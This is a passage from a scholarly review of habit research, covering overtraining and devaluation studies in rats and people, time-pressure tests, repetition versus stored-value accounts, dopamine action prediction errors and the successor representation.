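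A single animal can also be insensitive to an outcome's value in one response and sensitive to it in another. Bar Or and Klavir's overtrained mice kept pressing levers for a devalued reward, but their licking and visits to the magazine still depended on its value. The difference lasted for days, even after the mice had tasted the reward again without becoming ill. This fits Daw and colleagues' prediction that actions close to the reward stay goal-directed for longer. The result isn't decisive, because licking and approaching food may be Pavlovian responses.

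### One day against three

Tricomi and colleagues (2009) were the first to find the effect in people. They trained 16 people for one day and 15 for three days in a brain scanner. When one abstract image appeared, pressing a particular key could earn M&Ms, and when a second image appeared, pressing another key could earn corn chips. A reward became available every 10 seconds on average. Participants then ate one of the snacks until it no longer appealed to them. In an extinction test afterward, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group kept pressing for it.

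de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried five times between 2011 and 2016 to produce habits through extra training, and failed each time. Tricomi and colleagues' effect was so large that 16 participants should have been enough to replicate it. Aware that small studies often exaggerate effects, de Wit and colleagues used at least 24 people in each group.

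| Experiment | People | Less training | More training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A: avoiding shocks | 74 | 2 trials per stimulus | 33 trials per stimulus |
| 1B: avoiding loud noises | 72 | 4 trials per stimulus | 48, or 96 over two days |
| 2: earning coins under time pressure | 43 | 32 trials per stimulus | 160 trials per stimulus |
| 3A: the snack task in New York | 64 | Two 8-minute sessions | Twelve 8-minute sessions |
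| 3B: the snack task in Amsterdam | 51 | 16 blocks | 96 blocks |

In the avoidance experiments, participants pressed a foot pedal to cancel a shock to one wrist or a noise in one ear. The experimenters then disconnected the electrode on one wrist, or removed one earphone, so that one of the two responses became useless. In Experiment 1A, participants cut the useless response by 74 percentage points and the useful one by 2, and the amount of training made no significant difference. Experiment 1B came closer to the expected loss of sensitivity with training. People given 48 trials per stimulus were less sensitive than those given 4 (p = 0.028), but people given 96 were not, although they should have been if practice was the cause.

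In Experiment 2, each participant trained on some stimuli for 32 repetitions and on others for 160, so that individual differences would cancel out. Participants learned which key earned which coin and were then told that two of the coins now lost them points. Each stimulus appeared for one second, and participants had to respond only if its coin was still worth having. They did about equally well on both sets of stimuli. The data were about four times as likely if the extra training had no effect on sensitivity to the coins' value as if it had one.

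The New York version of the snack task followed the original procedure closely but took place outside a scanner. People with one day of training made 1,897 presses on average, and people with three days made 8,642. Both groups pressed less for the snack they had just eaten, and the data again favoured no effect of training by about four to one. *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress*, an independent experiment on avoidance, also found no effect from five times as much training, though all of it took place in a single session.

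Pool and colleagues then ran the snack task in several laboratories with a preregistered analysis. Gera and colleagues (2023) tested participants in a scanner, as in the original study, where stress might have encouraged habits. Neither team found that three days of training made people less sensitive to outcomes than one day did.

### Did the snacks lose their value?

Both teams also found that, after either amount of training, only a minority of participants changed their pressing much. They concluded that the task produces habits within a day, so two more days of training would add little.

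Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, think that many of the people who kept pressing did so because they still wanted the snack, not out of habit. Participants knew they would not have to eat what they earned during the test, so they could have been collecting food for later. Some may have stopped eating early out of embarrassment or to finish sooner, and others may have pressed because they were bored. The amounts eaten in de Wit and colleagues' New York experiment make incomplete devaluation plausible. Participants ate 40 grams on average, but one ate only 2.1 grams and another ate 143.8.

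To test this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money. They recruited 123 students and excluded 16 who failed a test of which image went with which reward. Of the remaining 107, 55 trained for two blocks on one day and 52 for twelve blocks over three days. Pressing earned pictures of gold bars and diamonds, both of which added to a payment of up to €15. Participants then read a message about a crisis in which acquiring gold would reduce their money. They rated how pleasant they found each reward and went straight into the extinction test.

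Pressing for gold fell sharply in both groups, and training again had no significant effect on the difference in pressing between gold and diamonds (p = 0.17). But the evidence favoured no effect only weakly, by 1.6 to one.

To classify individuals, they used the same score as Pool and colleagues and Gera and colleagues:

B = (v₁ − v₀) − (d₁ − d₀)

Here v₀ and v₁ are the rates of pressing for the reward that kept its value, before and after devaluation, and d₀ and d₁ are the rates for the devalued one. Someone who presses four times a second throughout scores 0, and someone who stops pressing for gold but keeps pressing at that rate for diamonds scores 4. A statistical program then looks for clusters in the scores.

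Vázquez-Millán and colleagues had predicted a single, goal-directed cluster. They found two, but the larger one, with 71 people, was more sensitive to outcomes, and most of the 36 people in the other still scored above zero. The more sensitive cluster included 56% of the people with one day of training and 77% of those with three (p = 0.041). If one day had already produced habits in almost everyone, extra training should have left that percentage about the same or lowered it. The researchers suggest that people with more practice were less likely to misunderstand the announcement.

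They also found a fault in the score. Someone who had only ever pressed 0.2 times a second and then stopped pressing for gold completely would score just 0.2. Some people in their data never pressed for gold during the test but were still placed in the supposedly insensitive cluster.

Next, they checked whether the people who kept pressing were those who still liked the devalued reward. People changed their pressing less when the devaluation was less effective. This correlation appeared in the researchers' own data (ρ = 0.32), in Gera and colleagues' (ρ = 0.28) and in Pool and colleagues' (ρ = 0.20). Changes in hunger did not predict pressing. In both snack studies, people also came to like the snack that had not been devalued less than before, which would narrow the gap in pressing between the two snacks even if everyone were goal-directed.

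These correlations support the idea of incomplete devaluation, but liking accounts for only 4% to 10% of the variation in ranks. Ratings from a single moment are noisy, so the true relation may be stronger. Still, the analyses can't show that everyone who kept pressing wanted the reward.

A better devaluation can also make people stop without showing that they had no habit. Suppose a person's default policy is to press 90% of the time, with β = 5 and not pressing worth 0. If a full stomach makes the snack worth 0, the person still presses 90% of the time, because pressing and not pressing have equal value. If gold now costs money, so that a press is worth −1, the same person presses 6% of the time. Switching from snacks to losses would therefore make many more people count as sensitive to outcomes, even if everyone had the same habit. The experiment had no group tested with the original satiety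 method, and the announcement itself may have prompted people to plan. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reply that other experiments have detected habits after explicit instructions.

Some brain data favour Pool and colleagues' interpretation. In *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control* (2026), patterns of activity in the posterior putamen during initial learning predicted how 199 people would behave in a later devaluation test. Earlier studies had linked this part of the striatum to habits. Since the activity came before the devaluation, a failure to devalue the outcome could not have caused it. But the activity could reflect something other than an early habit, such as how closely people attended to which response earned which outcome.

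### How much practice is one day?

The disagreement depends partly on how a theory measures training. In the New York experiment, one day of training meant 1,897 presses, or about 950 for each snack. In Miller and colleagues' theory, with a learning rate of 0.01, habit strength would have almost stopped growing by then. One day would therefore already be overtraining, so the theory predicts little difference between one day and three.

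Rewards were much scarcer. Participants spent about 290 seconds of each session working, with a reward available every 10 seconds on average, so they could earn roughly 58 rewards in one day and 346 in three. This difference is close to the one between moderate and extended training in many rat experiments. A theory in which only rewarded presses strengthen the habit therefore gives more reason to expect an effect of training. The repeated null results count against such a theory more than against one in which repetition strengthens the habit regardless of value, provided that people could not override the habit.

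Laboratory training may also be too short or too concentrated to produce habits. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) notes that everyday habits take weeks or months to form, in familiar surroundings, and cites Adams's finding that spreading training out favours habits. It claims to have produced habits in people with a different procedure. The failed experiments in people don't rule out an effect of much longer training, although they originally set out to reproduce an effect that appeared in three days.

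### When pressing makes reward less likely

Experimenters can avoid the problem of lingering desire by changing the contingency instead of the reward. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments that did this, with 50, 57 and 147 participants analysed.

When a shape appeared on the screen, participants could press a key once per second to earn coins. During training, each second with a press had a 60% chance of a reward, and seconds without a press were never rewarded. Training ran over three days and included 24 blocks for one shape and 6 for another. In the test, the chance of a reward stayed at 60% with a press but rose to 90% without one, so ΔP went from 0.6 to −0.3. Over a two-minute block, a participant would earn about 72 rewards by always pressing and about 108 by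 never pressing.

| Experiment | Shape | Pressing in training | Pressing in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 blocks | 88% of seconds | 36% |
| 1 | 24 blocks | 90% | 38% |
| 2 | 6 blocks | 88% | 63% |
| 2 | 24 blocks | 92% | 62% |
| 3 | 6 blocks | 91% | 38% |
| 3 | 24 blocks | 91% | 40% |

Four times as much training made almost no difference. In Experiment 1, a comparison of only each person's first test block gave weak evidence of stronger habits for the overtrained shape (p = 0.062). Molinero and colleagues ran the larger third experiment to check this and found no such evidence (p = 0.38).

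Prior experience of a change in contingency seems to have mattered more than practice. In Experiments 1 and 3, participants had already experienced a reversed contingency with a third shape on the first day. Participants in Experiment 2 had not, and they pressed far more during the test. This comparison is only suggestive because it is across separate experiments. People who kept pressing tended to believe that pressing still produced the reward, which would make their behaviour goal-directed but mistaken.

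This test is a poor way to tell stored values from planning. The stored value of a press would settle at about 0.6 during either amount of training, so a model-free learner would show no effect of overtraining. Such a learner could also learn during the test. With a learning rate of 0.1, the stored value of waiting would on average pass 0.6 after eleven seconds of not pressing. At the same learning rate, habit strength would also have levelled off well before the end of the shorter training. The results do count against a habit strong enough to control behaviour regardless of reward, since people more than halved their pressing in two of the experiments.

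Molinero and colleagues also criticise human studies in which the contingency weakens but stays positive. When pressing has no downside and raises the chance of reward even slightly, a person who wants the reward should press at every opportunity. In a study by Vaghi and colleagues, people with obsessive-compulsive disorder pressed more than others mainly under these weak but positive contingencies, so their persistence may have been sensible.

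### Giving people less time

Time pressure makes a difference that the self-paced tests did not show. Hardwick and colleagues (2019) taught people which of several responses went with each of four stimuli, in a single session or over several days. They then changed the correct responses for two of the stimuli. In the test, participants heard four evenly spaced tones and had to respond on the last one no matter when the stimulus appeared, so they had little time to prepare if it appeared late.

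Overtrained participants wrongly gave the old response more often than briefly trained ones did, but only when they had about 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare. With more time, both groups chose the new response. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026) reports that several other experiments have replicated the finding that old responses intrude when preparation time is short. Training for weeks instead of days did little to increase the intrusions.

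Zhang and colleagues' head-start model predicts this pattern. In the earlier lever-and-chain example, long training gave the lever a bigger head start, but after devaluation the preference for the chain grew faster. Suppose the rat has to make whichever response is ahead at the deadline.

| Steps before the deadline | After moderate training | After long training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lever | Lever |
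| 2 | Chain | Lever |
| 3 | Chain | Lever |
| 4 | Chain | Chain |

The effect of training appears only when the deadline is two or three steps, so an experimenter who always allowed four would wrongly conclude that overtraining had no effect.

Luque and colleagues added time pressure to an outcome devaluation test and measured how much slower people were when they had to replace a practised response. After three days of training, this delay was longer for overtrained responses when people had at most half a second to respond, but didn't differ when they had four seconds. Measuring a delay lets experimenters look for a habit even in people who choose correctly.

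Michiels, Man and colleagues (2026), in *The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching*, used a version of this test with 33 people in a brain scanner. Participants saw a cookie and chose which of two aliens to feed. One choice earned gold or a diamond, worth 100 points, and the other earned a coin worth 5. Some cookies appeared 3.5 times as often as others in training. When gold became worthless, the best response to a cookie that had earned gold was to feed the other alien for the coin. Participants' speed and accuracy fell further from their training levels on the cookies they had practised more often. Some of the extra slowing may be due to participants having responded faster to those cookies in training.

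The imaging results are less certain. People with more activity in the left posterior putamen during training later had larger switch costs (r = 0.48), but Michiels and colleagues tested more than 25 brain regions, and none of the correlations remained significant after correction for the number of regions. In a separate experiment with 26 people, stimulating the left premotor cortex improved performance in both training and devaluation. This suggests that the region matters for the task, but not that it specifically stores habits.

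In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025), people switched between two sets of learned behaviours. Overtrained participants favoured the more practised set at response times of about 0.5 to 1 second, but this bias had largely disappeared by 2.5 to 3 seconds. If overtraining had tired people or weakened their ability to plan, the bias should have lasted longer.

### Withholding a response or replacing it

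Even with deadlines, the tests don't all agree. Rafei and colleagues gave two groups the same training and then different tests. Everyone completed six online sessions of 240 trials, in which they helped a character contact four organisations by phone or bicycle. Some organisations led to pictures of faces and others to pictures of landscapes. Correct responses earned points.

In the devaluation test, 29 people learned that Sam had tired of one kind of picture and had to withhold their response to the organisations that led to it. In the remapping test, another 28 learned that two organisations now preferred the other method of contact. Both groups had to respond on the last of three tones, with 0.2 to 1.4 seconds to prepare. Rafei and colleagues had predicted more habitual responses at short preparation times in both tests, but the results differed between the two.

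The difference can't come from the length or type of training, because that was the same for everyone. It might arise because devaluation required people to remember an outcome and withhold a response, while remapping required them to replace one response with another. Du and Haith (2025) found much stronger signs of habit after a day of practice when people had to switch responses than when they had to withhold them. Overtraining affected withholding only for associations people had learned outside the laboratory, such as A with 1 and B with 2.

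Many experiments on training length may have found no effect because they required people to stop responding, rather than switch to a different response. This was true of the snack task, its money version, the avoidance tasks and the reversed contingency. Time pressure alone would not have fixed them, and de Wit and colleagues' Experiment 2, which did hurry people, also required them to withhold responses. But the devaluation test with aliens, in which people must switch, does detect overtraining, so devaluation itself isn't the problem.

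### Missing habits and overridden ones

The experiments with deadlines are good evidence that practice leaves a tendency to make the old response, and that people usually override it when they have time. If no habit had formed, extra practice should not have increased errors at half a second or delayed correct responses. Another plausible explanation is that people retrieve a well-practised belief about which key is correct before they retrieve the new one. But if that belief only links a picture to a key, this explanation predicts the same behaviour as a stimulus–response association.

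Action sequences explain these errors poorly, since participants made single responses to stimuli that appeared in an unpredictable order. Stimulus–response links, repetition without value and default policies fit the errors more easily, as does Keramati and colleagues' idea that habits save time. Stored values can explain errors in tasks that awarded points, but they are less useful for explaining those in Hardwick and colleagues' task, which had no obvious connection to reward.

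Nobody has shown that habits formed in the snack task, as Vázquez-Millán and colleagues acknowledge for their own version. Several theories predict that people trained with two response–outcome pairs and regular rest periods will stay goal-directed however long they train. The rate-correlation theory predicts this because pressing never becomes constant across the session. Tricomi and colleagues' original result is unexpected under these theories, and with 31 participants it may have been a chance finding.

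Extra time can't fully explain the difference between people and rats, because an overtrained rat in an extinction test has minutes to consider the lever and still presses it for food it would refuse. People may be better at overriding habits. Experimenters also tell people when an outcome has changed, which they can't do with rats.

The claim that a habit formed but was overridden could also be used to explain away any null result, so it needs separate evidence, such as a switch cost or errors that appear only at short deadlines. Rafei and colleagues' design could provide some of this evidence if it included people with only one day of training. If they differed from people with six days of training in the remapping test but not in the devaluation test, that would show that the same practice had produced a habit that only the remapping test could detect.

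## Does a habit store value or only past choices?

The errors people make under time pressure show that practice has a lasting effect, but not whether the resulting habit depends on past reward, as in the stored-value account, or on past choices, as in the repetition account. Ordinary training can't distinguish the two accounts because an agent that learns from reward repeats rewarded actions. For example, a rat that has pressed a lever 300 times for 300 pellets has both a high stored value for pressing and a high habit strength from repetition.

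The two accounts make different predictions after an unrewarded choice, which lowers a stored value but raises habit strength. But an animal in an easy task soon stops making such choices, and with only two options, avoiding one means repeating the other. Researchers have therefore designed tasks that separate how often people choose an option from how much reward it brings.

### Equal rewards, unequal practice

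Nebe and colleagues had people choose between pairs of shapes, each always worth 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 points. Two different shapes were worth 5 points, but they never appeared together in training. In each session, one appeared 30 times beside a 3-point shape and 10 times beside a 7-point shape. These numbers were reversed for the other. Anyone trying to earn points would choose the first shape about 30 times and the second about 10. Two 3-point shapes and two 7-point shapes were set up similarly. After every choice, participants saw how many points both shapes were worth, so they could learn the value of the shapes they rarely chose.

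After five days of training, with 160 choices a day, participants saw the equally valuable shapes together for the first time, in a test that did not show rewards. A learner with accurate stored values should have been indifferent between them. The 213 participants analysed tended to prefer the shape they had chosen more often, though the effect was small. Across all test trials, a one-standard-deviation increase in the difference in past choices raised the odds of choosing a shape by about 25% (b = 0.222, p < 0.001). The same increase in the difference in points multiplied the odds by more than nine (b = 2.258). Past choices mattered more for speed, where the two effects were nearly equal.

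A second task awarded no points. A coloured frame told people which of two figures to select, and in one pair it marked the same figure 80% of the time. The feedback was identical whichever figure they chose. When they later chose freely, a one-standard-deviation increase in the difference in past choices raised the odds of choosing the figure they had selected more often by about 15% (p = 0.039), but did not significantly affect how quickly they chose. Nebe and colleagues acknowledge that following an instruction may itself be rewarding.

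Stored value could also explain the result of the first task. The often-chosen 5-point shape was worth one point more on average than the shape it was paired with, while the other 5-point shape was worth one point less than its partner. People can't have chosen by relative value alone in the test, because they also preferred shapes worth more points in absolute terms. But a learner that stored a mixture of absolute and relative value would also show a small preference for the often-chosen shape. People's liking ratings count somewhat against this explanation, since they rose with a shape's points but not with how often it had been chosen.

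Model comparisons did not settle the question. The registered comparison favoured value learning alone over value learning combined with a record of past choices. An exploratory comparison favoured a combined model whose two weights had to add up to 10, for 211 of the 213 participants. This reversal is hard to interpret because the winning model looks like a restricted version of the combined model that lost, and a restriction shouldn't improve a model's fit to the data.

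The same people also did the snack devaluation task, a two-step task, and either a second devaluation task or a contingency degradation task. Nebe and colleagues estimated each person's missing score from the rest of the data. If repetition produced the habits in all of these tasks, people who were strongly influenced by past choices should have looked more habitual in the other tasks, but they did not. Among the measures based on choices, no correlation between any two habit tasks was larger than 0.09 in either direction, and among response times the largest was 0.20. Nebe and colleagues had set 0.5 as the minimum correlation that would indicate a common process. The value-based measures were not strongly correlated with each other either, so the result does not favor the view that habits store values. Nebe and colleagues did not measure how reliable the tasks were, so the low correlations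 may be due to unreliable measures.

### People who repeat their mistakes

Errors provide a more direct test. *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (Collins, 2025) applied this test to seven datasets with 594 people in total. In six of the datasets, participants learned by trial and error which of three keys went with each picture, and the feedback was always accurate. Each block contained two to six pictures. People can remember the answers for two pictures, but with six they have to rely more on some slower kind of learning.

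Each picture had two wrong keys. Whenever a participant pressed one, Collins counted how often they had already pressed each wrong key for that picture. Someone who learns from negative feedback should tend to press the wrong key they have tried less. People showed this tendency clearly when they had few pictures to learn, but it disappeared in six-picture blocks in four of the five datasets that included them. Late in learning in two datasets, people with many pictures to learn were more likely to press the wrong key they had tried more.

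Collins explains this with two processes. Working memory holds a weight W for each picture and key, starting at W₀ = 1/3. After a response earns a reward r, which is 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was not,

W ← W + α(r − W)

A correct response sets α to 1, so working memory stores it perfectly after one trial. All the other weights then drift back towards their starting value:

W ← W + φ(W₀ − W)

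where φ is the rate of forgetting. The slow process also starts at 1/3, but it strengthens whichever key the person pressed, right or wrong:

H ← H + α_H(1 − H)

Each process turns its weights into a policy by softmax, and the person's choices follow a mixture:

π(a | s) = ρ_WM π_WM(a | s) + (1 − ρ_WM) π_H(a | s)

ρ_WM = ρ · min(1, K/n)

Here n is the number of pictures, K is how many the person can hold in memory, and ρ is the weight on memory when all the pictures fit. If K is 3 and ρ is 0.9, memory has a weight of 0.9 with two pictures and 0.45 with six. The full model also includes random lapses and a tendency to press the same key twice in a row.

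The slow rule resembles the one that Miller and colleagues proposed, except that the strength of unpressed keys doesn't change. To see why Collins rejected a value learner as an alternative, suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and someone has pressed the same wrong key three times for one picture but has never tried the other wrong key.

| Slow process | Weight of the repeated error | Weight of the untried error |
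|---|---|---|
| Value learner | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Value learner that ignores errors | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Collins's association | 0.51 | 0.33 |

The value learner in the first row avoids the repeated error, and the one in the second row is indifferent. People did not avoid the repeated error with six pictures, even though working memory, which steers people away from recent errors, still had some influence. An indifferent slow process would therefore leave some avoidance. To cancel it, the slow process has to favour the repeated error, and only the association in the last row does so.

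Collins tried several changes to the value learner, including forgetting, favourite keys, policy compression and a memory that shuts off when there are too many pictures, but none reproduced the pattern of errors. Extra noise could hide the avoidance, but it would also predict much lower accuracy than people showed. People also don't seem to have simply treated errors as neutral. In one dataset, they lost a point for each error in half the blocks and earned nothing for errors in the rest, and they behaved the same way in both. In the seventh dataset, with 34 people, feedback was unreliable, and the correct key earned a reward 92% or 77% of the time. The association again fitted better than a value learner.

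The evidence against a pure value learner is strong, but outcomes still have some effect on the slow process. In the model that best fitted the six datasets with accurate feedback, α_H could be smaller after an error than after a correct response, by a factor that varied between people. Errors still strengthened the association, which a stored value can't explain, but correct responses could strengthen it more. This places the process somewhere between Thorndike's law of exercise and his law of effect. These data are a weak basis for conclusions about overtrained rats, because participants saw each picture only 10 to 15 times.

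### How two poor learners succeed together

By itself, the association would only make the person repeat whatever they had done before. The person can also use working memory to learn the task, but only when there are few pictures, and its contents soon fade.

Suppose there are six pictures, and memory supplies the right key half the time, while the person otherwise guesses among the three keys. The person is then correct on 67% of trials and presses each wrong key on 17%. After ten presentations at a learning rate of 0.1, the association for the correct key rises on average from 0.33 to about 0.67, and for each wrong key to about 0.44. When memory fails, the person no longer has to guess, because the association now favours the correct key. It does so because memory, which responded to the rewards, led the person to press that key more often.

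In Collins's simulations of a two-option task, the association alone stayed at chance, however often the better option was rewarded. When it shared control equally with a memory of each option's last outcome, the association came to favour the better option, and more strongly the more often that option was rewarded, as a value learner does. Many experiments that seemed to show people storing values may therefore have measured memory and repetition instead.

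Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, found a related problem with a different method. They collected over 600,000 choices from 862 people, who picked among four options whose payoffs drifted between 1 and 100 points. The best conventional model combined a single updated value for each option with a tendency to repeat or avoid the last choice. They compared this model with a recurrent network, which can keep a rich memory of past trials. They then built an intermediate model by replacing the conventional model's equations with neural networks that could learn any update rule but had access only to the same information.

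| Model | Choices predicted correctly in new participants |
|---|---|
| Chance | 25% |
| Best conventional model | 60.6% |
| Same structure, with any update rule | 60.8% |
| Recurrent network | 68.3% |

The flexible version did no better than the conventional one, so the problem is that one number per option leaves out too much of what people remember, whatever formula updates it. This supports Collins's view that memory produces some of the behavior researchers had attributed to value learning. It doesn't support repetition in particular, because the two weaker models already included a tendency to repeat. But that tendency covered only the last choice, so the comparison did not test a habit that builds up over hundreds of trials. Constantly drifting payoffs would also make such a habit less likely to form.

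### A dopamine signal for unexpected actions

The stored-value account owes much of its appeal to dopamine neurons that seem to signal reward prediction errors. A repetition account would be more plausible if the brain also had a signal for learning from actions. Its natural form is the action prediction error, which is the difference between the action taken and how strongly the animal's habits predicted it:

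δ_A = x(a) − H(s, a)

In Miller and colleagues' rule for habit strength, the error is x(a) minus the current habit strength, where x(a) is 1 for the action the animal takes. The error doesn't depend on the reward. If a mouse's habit strength for going left after a low sound is 0.2, going left produces an error of 0.8. After much practice, the habit strength might be 0.9, and the error would be 0.1.

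Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues looked for this signal in mice (*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, 2025). A mouse poked its nose into a central port, heard a burst of mostly low or mostly high tones, and went to a port on the left or right for water. The experimenters recorded dopamine in the tail of the striatum and in the ventral striatum, where dopamine is known to track reward.

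Dopamine in the tail rose when the mouse turned towards the side opposite the recording site. Several findings suggest that it reflected how unexpected the movement was:

- The response shrank as mice learned the task, even after the experimenters allowed for changes in speed and turning angle.
- It was smaller when the mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard that sound.
- When white noise replaced the familiar sound, the same movement produced a larger response.
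- Unexpectedly large or missing rewards made no significant difference.

In the ventral striatum, dopamine changed with reward, as a reward prediction error should.

The experimenters then tested whether the signal causes learning. Mice that had lost the tail of the striatum or its dopamine supply learned more slowly and ended up less accurate. In other mice, the experimenters stimulated dopamine release in the tail as the animal chose, on trials when the sound called for one particular side. Over the session, the mice became biased towards that side. The stimulation did not change the choice on the same trial, and it had no effect when it came with the outcome instead. Mice also did not seek out or avoid a place where they received it. The stimulation seems to have strengthened the link between sound and movement without acting as a reward.

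In simulations, a learner with only action prediction errors never did better than chance, for the same reason that Collins's association fails on its own. A learner with only reward prediction errors learned the task, and one with both learned it faster. As in the simulations, control of the mice's choices seemed to shift during training. Silencing neurons in the tail of the striatum had little effect early on, but it consistently disrupted choices once the mice were right more than about 65% of the time.

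Greenstreet and colleagues note that models with action prediction errors can explain why habits survive devaluation, but they did not report testing whether trained mice kept going to the port after the water was made less desirable. Although the dopamine signal did not depend on the size of the reward, the mice's choices still might have. The experiments establish a plausible way for the brain to build a value-free habit, but they don't show whether overtrained rats form habits this way.

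The recordings also depend on placing the probe within a small region. *Nigrostriatal dopamine pathway regulates auditory discrimination behavior* reports that dopamine in the auditory part of the striatum responded to tones, and more strongly to a reward than to its absence. The paper concludes that this signal was not a reward prediction error. Greenstreet and colleagues also found reward responses, but just in front of the tail of the striatum. They excluded eight mice for showing such responses, which would be circular if the responses were the only evidence of a misplaced probe. However, they checked six of the eight under a microscope and found the probe outside the tail in all six.

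### Replies from the stored-value side

A defender of stored values can accept all this and still doubt that it applies to the classic habits. Rats need the dorsolateral striatum to keep pressing for a devalued pellet, but Greenstreet and colleagues' evidence comes from a different region. *Distinct temporal difference error signals in dopamine axons in three regions of the striatum* reports errors of the kind that multi-step value learning requires in the dorsolateral striatum and two other regions. Greenstreet and colleagues suggest that movement-related dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum may also be an action prediction error, but they did not test this.

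Value learning may also be present in Collins's task without showing up. A model that combined working memory, association and value learning fitted her data less well than the model without values, but it could reproduce the pattern of errors. Collins therefore doesn't rule out a role for stored values in other tasks, or a version of value learning she did not try. Morris and Cushman's participants repeated first choices that had led to high scores, even when a planner would not have repeated them. This looks like value learning, although a memory of the last score might explain some of it. In other experiments, people chose between options long after training, without feedback and when working memory could no longer help, and their choices fitted standard value learning.

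Even the repetition account needs something that learns from reward. In Greenstreet and colleagues' model, the value system keeps its prediction of how much reward each sound signals after the habit has taken over the choice. A brain could therefore store values while its habits contain none. Defending the stored-value account of habit requires showing that stored values drive the response after the outcome has lost its worth, not just that they exist in the brain.

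### An experiment to decide between them

Collins recommends tasks that separate the history of choices from the history of rewards. An experiment with rats could do this and include devaluation. The experimenter presents one lever at a time to control how often the rat presses each. The rat presses the left lever 400 times for one drop of sucrose per press and the right lever 100 times for four drops per press, so it earns 400 drops from each. Every press delivers sucrose, which makes the reward equally predictable on both levers. Predictability matters because Bouton's rats formed habits only when they could earn a pellet in every tone.

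The experimenter then pairs sucrose with illness, away from the levers, and offers both levers together in extinction. If one drop was worth 0.25 and four drops 1, and β is again 5, the accounts predict very different first choices.

| What controls the choice | Chance of choosing the left lever |
|---|---|
| Stored values of 0.25 and 1 | 2% |
| Habit strengths of 0.8 and 0.2 | 95% |
| Associations that grow with total reward | 50% |
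| A planner that knows the sucrose is bad | 50% |

A second group, for which sucrose stays good, would distinguish the last two rows. In that group, a planner would nearly always choose the right lever, but the associations would still favour neither lever.

Rats with two levers often stay goal-directed, so the experimenter might have to silence the dorsomedial striatum during the test to reveal any habit. The habit strengths in the table also depend on the rat treating the chamber as the same situation whether it contains one lever or two. If it doesn't, it might have no habit of choosing between the levers. The experimenter could check this by letting some rats choose freely on a few training trials and forcing the remaining presses to keep the totals at 400 and 100.

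## Does a response to changed outcomes show planning?

A habit of either kind can leave a rat pressing for a pellet it no longer wants. But a rat that stops pressing hasn't necessarily planned, because an agent can pass a devaluation test without looking ahead when it chooses. It can store where its behaviour usually leads, or it can revise its stored values between trials.

### Storing where behaviour leads

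The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, is a table of how often an agent expects to visit each state in future. For an agent that starts in state s and follows policy π,

M^π(s, s′) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ 1(sₜ = s′) | s₀ = s ]

where 1(sₜ = s′) is 1 if the agent is in state s′ at step t and 0 otherwise. The count includes the starting state. The agent keeps a separate list, r, of the reward it expects in each state, and works out the value of a state by multiplying visits by rewards:

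V^π(s) = Σₛ′ M^π(s, s′) r(s′)

or, for all states at once, V^π = M^π r.

Suppose pressing a lever opens a gate to a corridor, and the corridor ends at a tray with a pellet worth 1. The rat can instead pull a chain for sucrose worth 0.8. With γ = 1, a rat that always walks to the tray learns this table:

| Starting from | Visits to gate | Visits to corridor | Visits to tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
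| Corridor | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tray | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only the tray has a reward, so the gate is worth 1 × 0 + 1 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, and the rat presses the lever.

If the experimenter spoils the pellets and lets the rat discover this at the tray, r(tray) falls to 0. The next time the rat is at the lever, the same sum gives 0 for the gate, so the rat pulls the chain and passes a devaluation test without imagining the walk down the corridor.

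Now suppose the pellets stay good, but the experimenter puts the rat in the corridor and lets it find that the corridor no longer reaches the tray. The corridor's row changes to 0, 1, 0. The gate's row stays at 1, 1, 1, because the rat hasn't been through the gate since the change. The gate therefore still seems worth 1, so the rat presses. A planner would follow the links one at a time, find that the route is blocked, and pull the chain.

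The rule for learning the table explains why the gate's row is out of date. When the agent moves from state s to state s⁺, it changes every entry in the row for s:

M(s, s′) ← M(s, s′) + α[1(s = s′) + γM(s⁺, s′) − M(s, s′)]

This is the multi-step rule for stored values with visits in place of rewards, and it changes a state's row only when the agent leaves that state. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* argues on this basis that seemingly model-based choices may rely on the same kind of computation as model-free learning. That would help explain how two such different methods could share the brain's dopamine circuits, a puzzle that *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* (2021) describes.

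The table can also be written as a sum, as *Reward Bases* (2024) shows:

M^π = I + γT^π + γ²(T^π)² + …

where I counts the present state and T^π contains the chance of moving from each state to each other state in one step. In the words of Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, the successor representation is a "compilation" of these single steps. An agent that has kept only the total can't replace one link in it. Unlike a stored value, the successor representation keeps rewards separate, but it still mixes transitions with policy.

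### A table for one policy

The one-step chances depend on what the agent does:

T^π(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) T(s′ | s, a)

The successor representation is therefore policy-specific. Suppose the lever now opens a door to a compartment with water worth 0.2 on the left and nothing on the right, so the rat always turns left. The experimenter then puts a pellet worth 1 on the right and places the rat directly in the compartment until it learns to turn right.

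When the rat returns to the lever, its table still predicts that pressing leads to one visit to the water and none to the pellet. It therefore values pressing at 1 × 0.2 + 0 × 1 = 0.2 and pulls the chain instead, which is worth 0.8. The rat knows where the pellet is and what the pellet is worth, but it has not connected pressing with the new turn. A planner would press, because pressing and then turning right is worth 1.

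The successor representation can also explain some older evidence for planning. In latent learning, animals explore a maze without reward and later find food there quickly, which psychologists took as evidence of a mental map. An agent that learned how often it expected to visit each place while exploring would also do well once it learned where the food was. But those expectations depend on how it moved, so it should do worse if it rarely took the useful routes while exploring. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) applies the successor representation to this kind of dependence.

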